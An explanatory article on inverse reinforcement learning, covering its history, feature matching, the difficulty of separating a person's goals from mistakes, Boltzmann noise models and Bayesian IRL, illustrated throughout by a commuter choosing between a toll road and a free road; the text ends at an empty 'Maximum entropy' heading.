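# Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering human goals from noisy behaviour

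## The problem of inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical score for success and a machine learns to behave in ways that earn a high score. IRL reverses this process by starting with observed behaviour and inferring the score that would explain it. Engineers use IRL to train robots from examples, biologists use it to study animals, and some researchers in AI safety hope it could help AI systems learn what people want.

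A commuter can drive to work on a toll road, which takes 25 minutes and costs five dollars, or on a free road, which takes 45 minutes. Over ten mornings she takes the toll road eight times and the free road twice. This record fits three different explanations. The most obvious is that she values the time saved more than the money and took the free road by mistake, perhaps because she missed a turning. Or she may have had no early meeting on those two days and chosen the free road to save the toll. It is even possible that she mainly wants to save money and that the eight toll-road trips were the mistakes.

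### Markov decision processes

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices made one after another. Its parts are these:

- A *state* $s$ is the situation at one moment. It has to contain everything that bears on what happens next.
- An *action* $a$ is something the agent can do in that state.
- The *transition probabilities* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.
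- The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives a number for each state and action, which measures how good it is by the agent's own goals.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value.

For the commuter, the state might include the time she leaves home, the traffic and the balance on her toll account. The actions are taking one road or the other, and the transitions include the odds of reaching the office by nine. If the state includes the account balance, today's trip affects tomorrow's state, and taking the slow road early in the month may leave her enough money to take the toll road later.

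A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If all ten mornings count as the same state, the commuter's observed policy is 0.8 for the toll road and 0.2 for the free one. The value of a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$. The *action value* $Q$ separates out the very next step:

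$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

$Q$ is the reward for doing $a$ now, plus the discounted value of the next state if the agent follows its policy afterwards. A policy is optimal when, in every state, it uses only actions with the highest $Q$.

Reinforcement learning solves the forward problem of finding the best policy, or way to behave, for a given reward $R$. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the policy. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) compares the two for students. In the forward problem, the learner knows or observes the reward and has to discover how the world works. In the inverse problem, it may already know how the world works but does not know the reward of the agent it watches. In practice, it seldom sees the agent's whole policy, only *demonstrations*, which are recorded stretches of behaviour.

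If the agent never errs, the reward function must satisfy a set of inequalities: $Q$ for each action the agent takes must be at least as high as $Q$ for each alternative. In the commuter's case, we can treat each trip as complete in itself, so $Q$ is simply the reward. If a minute of her time is worth $v$ dollars, the toll road scores $-25v - 5$ and the free road $-45v$. The toll road is therefore better if $v$ is above 0.25, or fifteen dollars an hour, and the free road is better if $v$ is below that. She took both roads from the same state, so both must be optimal, which means she is indifferent between them and values her time at exactly fifteen dollars an hour. The inference would be the same if she had split her mornings five and five, or nine and one.

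That is a poor reading of eight against two, and it results from assuming perfect choice. Any inference from policy to reward needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces her behaviour, including her errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most IRL algorithms use a fairly simple model, some form of noisy optimality, while the real relation between human preferences and behaviour is extremely complex.

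### Where the idea came from

Economists encountered this problem first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on choices alone. Someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another has revealed that she prefers the first. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) place IRL in this tradition, but note that current work on eliciting preferences mostly deals with single decisions, while IRL deals with long sequences of them.

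Control engineers studied the question for machines. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory. A control law is the engineer's counterpart of a policy, and a performance index is the quantity that the law is supposed to optimise. Kalman asked for all the performance indices for which a given law is optimal. He answered the question completely for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic losses. The restriction matters because any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some loss function if the choice of function is unrestricted.

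Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, applied Kalman's problem to people. They took published mathematical descriptions of human operators who worked a control to cancel an error on a display, and calculated what weights on the error and its rates of change each operator would have to be minimising. Some of the weights were negative, which would imply that the operator wanted more error. In one set of data this happened in all eight conditions. Obermayer and Muckler considered that the operators might not be optimising, that the quadratic index might be the wrong form, or that the fitted descriptions might omit something the operators were responding to. In one case they added a moderate response to a missing variable and obtained an acceptable index. The study was exploratory, with generally one subject per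 condition, so it cannot settle which explanation is right. It is also an early example of a choice central to inverse reinforcement learning, which is what to treat as error and what to treat as purpose. The descriptions included a reaction delay, which Obermayer and Muckler left out of the calculation because they assumed it was "inadvertent" and no part of what the operator was trying to do. This was their own judgement, since the distinction could not be determined from the tracking records.

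Stuart Russell's three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), gave inverse reinforcement learning its present name. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found it too large to be useful on its own. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. They therefore used a heuristic to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

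### Matching features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) turned IRL into a practical way to teach machines. Its main example is motorway driving, in which a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and many other things. Abbeel and Ng admit that they can drive competently but could not write down the reward function for driving well.

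They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists facts about the state (a collision, the middle lane) and the unknown weights $w$ express how much each one matters. Add up the discounted features that a policy can expect to meet along the way and the result is a vector, its feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$. The value of the policy is then just $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Now suppose that a learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. For weights of length at most 1,

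$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \epsilon.$$

The learner does about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward function, whatever that function's weights are, so nobody needs to know them.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts a list with an arbitrary policy and searches for the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms it by the widest margin. It adds the best policy for those weights to the list, then searches for the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every listed policy by the widest margin. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below $\epsilon$, at which point a suitable random mixture of the listed policies matches the demonstrator.

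The commuter's case can be worked by hand with two features, "slow trip" and "toll paid". Her average over the ten mornings is (0.2, 0.8). If the algorithm starts from "always take the free road", which gives (1, 0), the weights that favour her most point along the difference, (−0.8, 0.8). The best policy for those weights is "always take the toll road", which gives (0, 1). Her average lies on the line between the two policies, so no weights can score her above both, and the search ends. The result is a mixture that takes the toll road with probability 0.8 and the free road with probability 0.2. However, the weights imply that she likes paying tolls. Starting from "always take the toll road" would have produced the same mixture but weights of (0.2, −0.2), which imply that she likes slow trips and dislikes tolls.

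Abbeel and Ng's guarantee rests on matching features, and they say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He treats the "reward function" in each round as a classifier that tells the expert apart from the imitations produced so far. Matching features therefore doesn't separate the expert's goals from her mistakes. The learner averages the commuter's two slow mornings with the other eight and reproduces them, whether or not she regretted them.

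The method worked well as a way to learn a task. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. It needed far fewer demonstrations to come close to the expert's performance than three simple copying methods did. One of these repeated the expert's action on any square the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The comparison somewhat favours Abbeel and Ng's method, because it planned with the exact transition probabilities and the copying methods did not use them. In a driving simulator, one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm produced a recognisable version of every style. The weight on collisions was negative for the careful style and positive for the one that aimed to hit cars. Abbeel and Ng note that the weights mostly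 make intuitive sense, but that their theory does not guarantee this.

### Why infer a goal at all

Even if matching behaviour is enough to perform a task, Abbeel and Ng favour recovering a reward function over copying the actions directly. They cite the founding assumption of reinforcement learning, that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. The commuter's full policy would have to list what she does for every combination of traffic, weather, departure time and account balance, while her goal might be a single number, the price she puts on an hour. The theory of feature matching supports this in one respect, because the number of demonstrations that suffices for its guarantee depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

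Transfer matters more in practice. Suppose the toll doubles to ten dollars. A copier has only the old habit to go on and takes the toll road eight times in ten. A learner that has inferred the worth of her time can work out the new answer: at forty dollars an hour the toll road is still the better choice, and at twenty it no longer is. (Ten mornings at one price cannot tell those two apart. It would take trips at other prices as well.)

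Inferring goals could also let a system do better than the person who gave the demonstration. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* explicitly aims to estimate agents' preferences in order to construct improved policies for the task they are attempting. A navigation system that had learned the commuter's goal could put her on the toll road all ten mornings. This would help her if the two slow trips were mistakes, but if they were deliberate, the system would have spent ten dollars that she had chosen to keep. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where it does not much matter whether the inferred preferences are the real ones, from understanding what someone wants, where it matters more than anything else.

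In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano defends a proposal to train AI systems to take whatever action their human overseer would most approve of, which is a policy with no explicit goal behind it. Other researchers had objected that goals are simpler to learn than policies, that data about human goals is plentiful while feedback on single decisions is hard to get, and that a system guided by approval can never surpass its overseer's judgement. He replies that a policy learner can use goal inference as one of its tools. If you were in the system's place, working for an alien overseer, a sensible strategy would be to watch the aliens, run an IRL algorithm to estimate what they value, and help them get it. Over the long run, a policy learner should therefore earn at least as much approval as it would by relying on goal inference alone. It would need little extra feedback, just enough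 to confirm that overseers approve of actions that lead to the outcomes they want. Unlike a pure IRL system, it could also treat the inferred goal as an approximation and depart from it when it predicts that people would object to the result.

The reply is convincing about efficiency, but Christiano is more tentative about surpassing human judgement. He prefers to let the overseer consult another AI system of the same kind, so that together they can judge what one person could not. The IRL approach is to split human decisions into a rational part and a noisy or irrational part, discard the noisy part, and pursue the rational part with better planning. He finds that appealing and thinks it "remains to be seen whether it can work". Approval has the same difficulty, though, because the commuter's approval of a route is also behaviour, and she can be as hasty or as misinformed when she approves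 as when she drives.

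## What "white-box" means when the system observed is a person

The commuter's record shows what she did on ten mornings, but a navigation system would also need to know why she did it to help her. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, distinguished three levels of knowledge an observer can have about an agent. An observer with *black-box* knowledge knows the agent's policy and can predict what it will do in every situation. One with *white-box* knowledge knows the algorithm behind the policy, including its modules and how information flows between them. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels that identify which module represents the agent's beliefs, which represents its preferences and which selects its actions.

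Full black-box knowledge of the commuter would be a table showing which road she takes at every hour, toll and level of traffic. White-box knowledge might be that some process in her head multiplies two stored numbers and sends her to the toll road if the product exceeds the toll. An observer with structured white-box knowledge would also know that one number is the time she believes the toll road saves and the other is the price she puts on her time.

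IRL starts from partial black-box data and tries to reach structured white-box knowledge, so it must infer both the behaviour it hasn't observed and the internal structure that produces it. Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the commuter values the time she expects to save on the toll road at $6.67. She may believe, correctly, that the road saves 20 minutes and value her time at $20 an hour, or she may believe that it saves 40 minutes and value her time at $10 an hour. Either way, she pays the $5 toll and would stop paying if it rose above $6.67. But if a helper told her the true saving, she would keep paying in the first case and switch to the free road in the second, where 20 minutes are worth only $3.33 to her.

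The other gap is between the algorithm and its labels. An observer who could read both stored numbers would still have to decide which was the belief and which was the price, since multiplication gives the same answer in either order. Armstrong's examples include a labelling in which "beliefs" and "preferences" only pass information along and the "action selector" does all the processing. Preferring simple explanations helps an observer choose among algorithms, but Armstrong had already helped prove that it does not identify the right labels.

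### The engineers' black, white and grey boxes

Armstrong took his inspiration from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of changing systems from records of their inputs and outputs. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave early definitions of black and white boxes in a preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961). He defined a black box as a device, such as an electrical circuit, that performs a definite operation on its input, though the engineer need not know how. A white box is a similar device that the engineer has built to a known plan.

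Wiener wanted to use white boxes to imitate a black one. He would feed the same random electrical noise into the black box and a set of white boxes, multiply each white box's output by the black box's output, and average the product over time. Each average gives that white box's weight in a combination that behaves like the black box. Feedback devices can set the weights automatically. The combination does the same job as the original, but Wiener notes that its internal structure "may be vastly different".

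Programmers build a model of a person with a reward function and a rule for choosing actions. An IRL algorithm then adjusts the reward function until the model's choices resemble the person's. The programmers know how every part of the model works, but a good match does not show that the person has the same parts.

Engineers now treat black and white as the ends of a scale. In *Perspectives on System Identification*, Ljung calls a model white if engineers derive it from first principles, and off-white if they know its structure but have to estimate some of the constants. A black-box model is a flexible mathematical surface that they fit to the data. Grey-box models lie between these extremes, because some insight into the system narrows the range of models before the fitting begins. One of Ljung's examples is an immersion heater. No linear model can predict the water's temperature from the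 voltage, but school physics shows that the heating depends on power, which depends on the square of the voltage. A linear model may therefore work if its input is the squared voltage.

IRL resembles an off-white model in form, since it has a fixed structure and unknown parameters. But its structure deserves less trust than the heater's, because it rests on an assumption about how people choose rather than on established physics. A close fit to past behaviour does little to support that assumption. Ljung (2007), in *Some Aspects on Nonlinear System Identification*, repeats an old joke that four adjustable parameters are enough to draw an elephant and a fifth will make it wag its tail. The real test is how well the model predicts new data.

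### Three meanings of the word

People who call a method white-box may mean that the observer has access to the person's internals, that the model has explicit labelled parts, or that people can read and edit the resulting reward function. A method can have any of these without the others.

IRL uses only demonstrations as data, so it gives no access to a person's internals. Armstrong points out that people have somewhat better access to one another. Someone who sees a speaker freeze on stage can infer that the speaker is afraid, because people have a working theory of other minds. An IRL algorithm has only the parts of that theory that its programmers write into the behavioural model.

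IRL does have labelled parts, but the programmers choose them before seeing any data. They decide that the model will contain a reward function and a rule for turning rewards into choices, then use the demonstrations to estimate the numbers. In a conclusion such as "she values an hour at twenty dollars", the commuter's record helps determine the figure, but the form comes entirely from the model. If the programmers had chosen a model of habits, the same ten mornings would have led to a conclusion about habits.

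Whether people can read the learned reward depends on how the programmers represent it. Abbeel and Ng's driving weights were readable because each one applied to a named feature, such as collisions. If the reward is a large neural network, the model still has a part labelled "reward", but nobody can tell what it rewards by looking at its weights.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose making inspection and editing the main purpose. They object that current methods learn the reward and the policy together, so engineers cannot correct a safety standard without retraining the system, or reuse it in another. Instead, a model would learn directly from expert data to give higher scores to situations that resemble the data. A separate function, which people could adjust, would turn the score into a reward, and teams of auditors and automated testers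 would search for errors and patch them. They see uses in robotics, groups of interacting agents and language models.

Malomgré and Simoens call this a blueprint, and they presented it in a conference track for "blue sky" ideas. They illustrate it with a toy three-dimensional world in which an audit catches one faulty extrapolation and a patch corrects it. The proposal also doesn't account for how a person chooses. Applied to the commuter, it would tend to score toll-road trips above free-road trips simply because her record contains more toll-road trips. People might be able to read and edit such a reward, but it would measure how typical a trip is of her, not how much she wants it.

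### Predicting with and without a goal

*Behavioural cloning* trains a model to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each situation without inferring a reward function. From the commuter's ten mornings, it learns to take the toll road with probability 0.8. A toll company that only wants to forecast traffic could use any pattern that improves its predictions, such as the weekday or the weather, even if it is unrelated to her reasons. Both approaches are black-box. Given enough ordinary mornings, either might forecast her choices better than IRL, because neither has to fit the data to a goal.

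IRL has the advantage when conditions change, as when the toll doubles, because a cloned policy can only continue the old habit. Engineers face the same difficulty with machines. Schoukens and Ljung (2019) explain in *Nonlinear System Identification* that data on a complex nonlinear system give no information about its behaviour outside the range they cover. They advise engineers to avoid extrapolation "at all cost" unless physical insight can fill in the shape of the model there. In IRL, the assumption that people pursue goals takes the place of that physical insight. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), that every learning method needs some bias that controls how it generalises, and that IRL works by "building in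 this agent-based assumption into behavior modeling".

The assumption can also make the model wrong. If the commuter takes the toll road to avoid a junction where she once had an accident, a higher toll may not change her route, and a model that includes only time and money will predict her behaviour incorrectly. Hadfield-Menell describes the general trade-off. The more a designer assumes about how the data relate to what people want, the faster the system can learn, but the more likely it is to make a mistake it cannot recover from.

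### Would a brain scan settle it?

The trouble may lie in the data, and a look inside the person's head might show which actions were mistakes. An example from the same Future of Life Institute interview makes this plausible. Someone plays chess with the help of a program, and 90 per cent of its suggestions are bad moves. Most people would not say that the program shares the player's goal. Now suppose that the program searches for a win using the correct test for a win, and would always find one within ten steps, but usually runs out of computing power before it gets that far. When Hadfield-Menell starts with this description, people almost always call the program aligned but stupid. The moves are the same in both versions, but people who know how the program works see them as evidence of poor play rather than of a bad goal.

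The chess program's programmer wrote its test for winning and can point to it, but nobody has labelled the commuter's brain. A scan of every cell and connection would give white-box access without the structure. Biologists already have a small case of this in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose nervous system they have mapped completely. *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (2020) endorses the view that the map has been a good basis for experiments but has not explained anything by itself, and calls direct inference from wiring to function "at best, aspirational".

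Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, argue that even with the huge datasets they hope for, neuroscientists would have no way to tell whether the resulting insights were correct. The two researchers therefore tried the field's methods on a computer chip, which engineers already understand at every level.

Neuroscientists have a candidate for the part labelled "preferences", the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies at the front of the brain just above the eyes. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) reviews experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. Some cells tracked the value of a juice on offer, others the value of the chosen juice, and others which juice the monkey chose. Electrically stimulating the region could bias or disrupt the choices. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes cells that respond to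 an odour associated with a particular juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice, as expected if they track value. In people, according to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), part of the region tracks the rate at which they trade money for the sight of attractive faces.

The evidence that the brain keeps its values in this region is mixed, though. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that similar signals appear in several other regions, and that experiments which damaged or silenced the orbitofrontal cortex had conflicting effects on choice. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that silencing the middle part of the region did not change the animals' decisions.

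Even if the location were certain, the labels would still depend on behaviour. In the monkey experiments, researchers first inferred the relative values of the juices from the monkeys' choices and then used those values to interpret the cells. A scan of the commuter interpreted the same way would depend on whatever the researchers had assumed about her errors. The scan could still rule out some explanations. If she missed a turning, her value signal should have favoured the toll road right up to the junction. But if the signal favoured the free road on the two slow mornings, she might have cared more about money on those days, or random variation might have disturbed an unchanged preference. In the monkeys, too, the cells' activity fluctuated from trial to trial along with the choices. A recording of the fluctuation does not show whether to count it as part of the goal or as an error in pursuing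 it.

### If preferences are not a part at all

Searching for the right label assumes that something in the person matches it. One commenter on Armstrong's proposal doubted this. An agent's algorithm might have parameters $a, b, c, d$ and so on, while its preferences are some function $f(a,b,c,d,\dots)$ that only observers compute, to make sense of the agent's behaviour. The commuter might have a habit, a dread of being late and a vivid memory of last month's toll bill. "Twenty dollars an hour" would then be an observer's summary of their combined effect, and no scan would find it.

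Armstrong conceded most of this. He agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a robot, and also the way people interpret each other. A programmer could label the variables, but someone else's labels might be clearer or more useful. He still thought preferences might prove to be a natural abstraction once people had put some effort into defining them.

Armstrong defines preferences, beliefs and biases by adding assumptions until few labellings remain. Examples are that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that certain behaviours reveal a bias, and that a red face and shouting are signs of anger. People have to supply these assumptions explicitly, because an algorithm can gain at most unlabelled white-box knowledge from observation alone. Armstrong leaves open how many assumptions are needed. In his optimistic scenario, a few are enough for an algorithm to grasp how people understand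 one another and work out the rest. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even a large number of examples will not separate them.

Another commenter was more hopeful and gave the example of a hockey match. When the teams switch ends, it is much easier to describe what happens by treating what each team wants separately from how it plays. The commenter argued that if people find the idea of preferences so useful, a machine probably will too. Armstrong replied that people have a theory of mind that makes this separation easy for them, but that it might not be easy for a machine without one. He thought the question should be settled by experiment.

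His answer is good enough for prediction. A ring's centre of mass lies in the empty space in its middle, yet physicists use it to predict where the ring will land. The price of the commuter's time could be just as useful even if nothing in her brain stores it. The answer is weaker where a system has to correct her mistakes. The hockey teams' goals belong in the description because they help predict play, but two observers could define the commuter's preferences differently, agree on every prediction about her, and still disagree about whether the slow mornings were mistakes. Armstrong's extra assumptions could settle that disagreement, but only by defining what counts as a preference, and further records of her driving could not show that the definition was correct.

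## Noise: a person who usually picks the better action

An observer who assumes that the commuter never errs has to treat her as indifferent between the two roads once she has taken both. If she prefers the toll road every morning but misses the turning once in a hundred trips, that one trip is impossible under her true reward function and the observer's assumption. The observer therefore rejects the true reward function, even though the other 99 trips fit it.

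In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) describe the same problem in methods that look for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is both optimal and clearly better than any alternative. Often no such function exists, either because the person makes mistakes or because the model leaves out something the person responds to. A noise model gives every action some probability in every state, so a mistake lowers the probability of a goal without ruling it out. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain that this makes any set of demonstrations possible, even one that no interesting reward function makes optimal.

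### The Boltzmann rule

The usual noise model is Boltzmann rationality, named after a formula in statistical physics. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally ever after. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favours better actions, and the sum below the line makes the probabilities add up to one. For any two actions the sum cancels, so their relative odds depend only on the difference in value:

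$$\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(b \mid s)} = \exp\big(\beta\,[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)]\big).$$

If the toll road is better by 1 and $\beta = 1$, the commuter takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. If it is better by 3, she takes the worse road on about 5 per cent of mornings, and if it is better by 5, on fewer than 1 per cent. The rule therefore implies that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so it does not fit someone who misses one turning in a hundred regardless of how much the mistake matters.

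### Where the exponential comes from

One source of the rule is mathematical psychology. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) trace it to R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which a person picks an option with probability equal to its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. The odds between two options therefore stay the same whatever else is available. If desirability is the exponential of reward, Luce's formula becomes the Boltzmann rule.

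Luce's axiom does not explain why desirability should be exponential. Economists have an explanation in the theory of random utility, in which a person always picks the option with the highest utility but part of that utility is random. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, goes through the argument, using the economists' name for the same rule:

1. Option $i$ has utility $U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $V_i$ is the part an observer can model and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random term. The person picks the option with the largest $U_i$.
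2. The random terms are independent and all follow the same extreme value distribution, $\Pr(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-\beta x})$. This is a lopsided bell curve whose standard deviation is about $1.28/\beta$.
3. Option $i$ wins if it beats the best of the others. The maximum of several such variables has an extreme value distribution too, with the same spread and with its peak at $V^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{j \ne i} e^{\beta V_j}$. A contest among many options thus reduces to a contest between two.
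4. The difference between two independent extreme value terms follows a logistic distribution, which gives $P(i) = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta(V_i - V^*)})$.
5. Since $e^{\beta V^*}$ equals $\sum_{j \ne i} e^{\beta V_j}$, substituting it gives $P(i) = e^{\beta V_i} / \sum_j e^{\beta V_j}$, the Boltzmann rule.

The random terms outweigh the values as $\beta$ approaches zero, so every option becomes equally likely. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the random terms shrink to zero and the person always takes the best option.

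The derivation leaves open what the random term stands for. The economist Daniel McFadden made the model a practical tool for studying choices such as how people travel. He wrote in Access Magazine that he drew on Luce and on earlier work by Thurstone and Marschak, and that the randomness came from a distribution of tastes. As the cost of an option changes, people with different tastes switch at different points. The random term covers whatever the researcher cannot see, so nobody has to make a mistake under this interpretation.

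IRL researchers usually treat the same term as error. For the commuter, $\varepsilon$ could represent a missed turning or a cancelled meeting that left her in no hurry. The formula gives the same probabilities either way, so even a perfect fit would not show that the two slow mornings were mistakes.

### Ten mornings as evidence

With a noise model, an observer can weigh the commuter's record instead of merely checking it for contradictions. Take two hypotheses: the toll road is better for her by 1, or it is worse by 1. Let $p = 1/(1+e^{-\beta})$ be the probability that she takes whichever road she prefers. If she prefers the toll road, the probability of her ten choices is $p^8(1-p)^2$. If she prefers the free road, it is $(1-p)^8p^2$. The ratio of the two is

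$$\frac{p^8(1-p)^2}{(1-p)^8p^2} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{6} = e^{6\beta}.$$

The two free-road trips cancel two of the toll-road trips, and the remaining six each multiply the odds by $e^{\beta}$. Starting from even odds, the observer reaches these conclusions:

| β | Chance she takes the road she prefers | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she prefers the toll road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
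| 0.2 | 0.55 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 403 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.993 | about 10 trillion | almost 1 |

The same record can justify near-certainty or only mild suspicion, depending on how careful the observer thinks she is. The observer's prior beliefs matter more when $\beta$ is low. Suppose the observer initially thinks she is ten times more likely to prefer the free road than not. After seeing the record, the observer would be 98 per cent sure of the opposite if $\beta = 1$, but only 25 per cent sure if $\beta = 0.2$.

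In the last row of the table, where $\beta = 5$, the observer is almost certain that she prefers the toll road, yet someone that careful would hardly ever take the wrong road twice in ten mornings. Even under the better hypothesis, her exact sequence of choices has a probability of about 4 in 100,000, compared with 6 in 1,000 at $\beta = 1$. The likelihood ratio only compares the two hypotheses with each other, so it can strongly favour one even when both fit the data badly.

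If the observer lets the size of the gap vary as well, the best fit is the one that predicts her actual share of toll-road trips, 0.8. Writing $\Delta$ for the gap in value, this requires

$$\beta\Delta = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

The record determines only the product of $\beta$ and the gap, so a gap of 1 with $\beta = 1.39$ fits exactly as well as a gap of 10 with $\beta = 0.139$. The toll road saves 20 minutes and costs five dollars, so if a minute of her time is worth $v$ dollars, the gap in dollars is $20v - 5$. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ per dollar concludes that she values her time at about 19 dollars an hour, while one who assumes $\beta = 0.2$ per dollar concludes that she values it at about 36.

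Observing trips at a different toll would help. Suppose the toll rises to ten dollars and she now takes each road half the time. If $\beta$ has stayed the same, the 20 minutes must be worth ten dollars to her, or 30 dollars an hour, and $\beta$ is 0.28 per dollar. The dollar value she puts on time is how much she minds losing a minute divided by how much she minds losing a dollar, so the scale of the noise cancels out.

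Bierlaire notes that choices identify only the products of the scale parameter with the weights on time, cost and so on, so modellers commonly set the scale to 1 and estimate the weights. A commuter who cares little about both time and money but chooses carefully looks the same as one who cares a great deal about both but chooses carelessly. This doesn't matter for picking her route, but it does if the system has to decide how much her mistakes harm her or weigh her interests against another driver's.

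All these calculations treat the ten mornings as independent and her errors as random. A systematic error, such as a false belief about how long the free road takes, would bias her choices in the same direction every day, so more mornings would only make the observer more confident in the wrong goal.

### Inferring a whole reward function

The commuter's case has two hypotheses and one decision. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the same reasoning in 2007 to every possible reward function in a Markov decision process. They assume that the person they observe, the expert, is trying to maximise total reward and is not experimenting, and that her policy does not change over time. Her choices are then independent of one another once the reward function is given, and the probability of the whole record is a product:

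$$P(\text{record} \mid R) = \prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a_i;R))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a';R))}.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by a prior probability $P(R)$ and rescales the result, which gives a posterior distribution over reward functions.

The sums in the denominators have to stay in the calculation because each one depends on $R$, although the paper's formula for the posterior combines them into one constant. Without them, a reward function that gave both roads a hundred extra points would seem to explain the commuter's record far better, even though it predicts the same choices.

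An observer can use the prior to express what she knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, and one concentrated around zero when most states probably carry little reward. For tasks with a goal to reach, they suggest a prior that favours rewards near the top or bottom of the range. In a test on adventure games, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar situations. They also show that Ng and Russell's original algorithm is a special case of their method. If the expert's full policy is known and optimal, that algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior that favours rewards near zero.

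Computing the posterior exactly is impractical, so the PolicyWalk algorithm draws samples from it. It starts at a random reward function on a grid and works out the optimal policy for it. It then proposes a small change to the rewards and checks whether the old policy is still optimal. If it isn't, a few steps of planning usually make it optimal again. PolicyWalk always accepts the proposal if the new reward function is more probable than the old one. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the new function's posterior probability divided by the old one's. After many steps, the distribution of the reward functions it has visited approximates the posterior.

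How to summarise the samples depends on their use. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the average reward function has the smallest expected loss. At $\beta = 0.2$, the commuter's toll road is better by 1 with probability 0.77 and worse by 1 with probability 0.23. On average it is better by 0.54, so a navigation system should choose it. But 0.54 is a poor description of her preference, since the only two values considered possible are 1 and −1.

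They tested the method on simulated agents in randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One agent had learned by trial and error but had not reached the best policy. The other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value. Neither agent was built to follow the Boltzmann rule, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. However, both agents were close to optimal and had none of a person's habits or false beliefs. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments, because it is hard to scale up.

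### Maximum entropy

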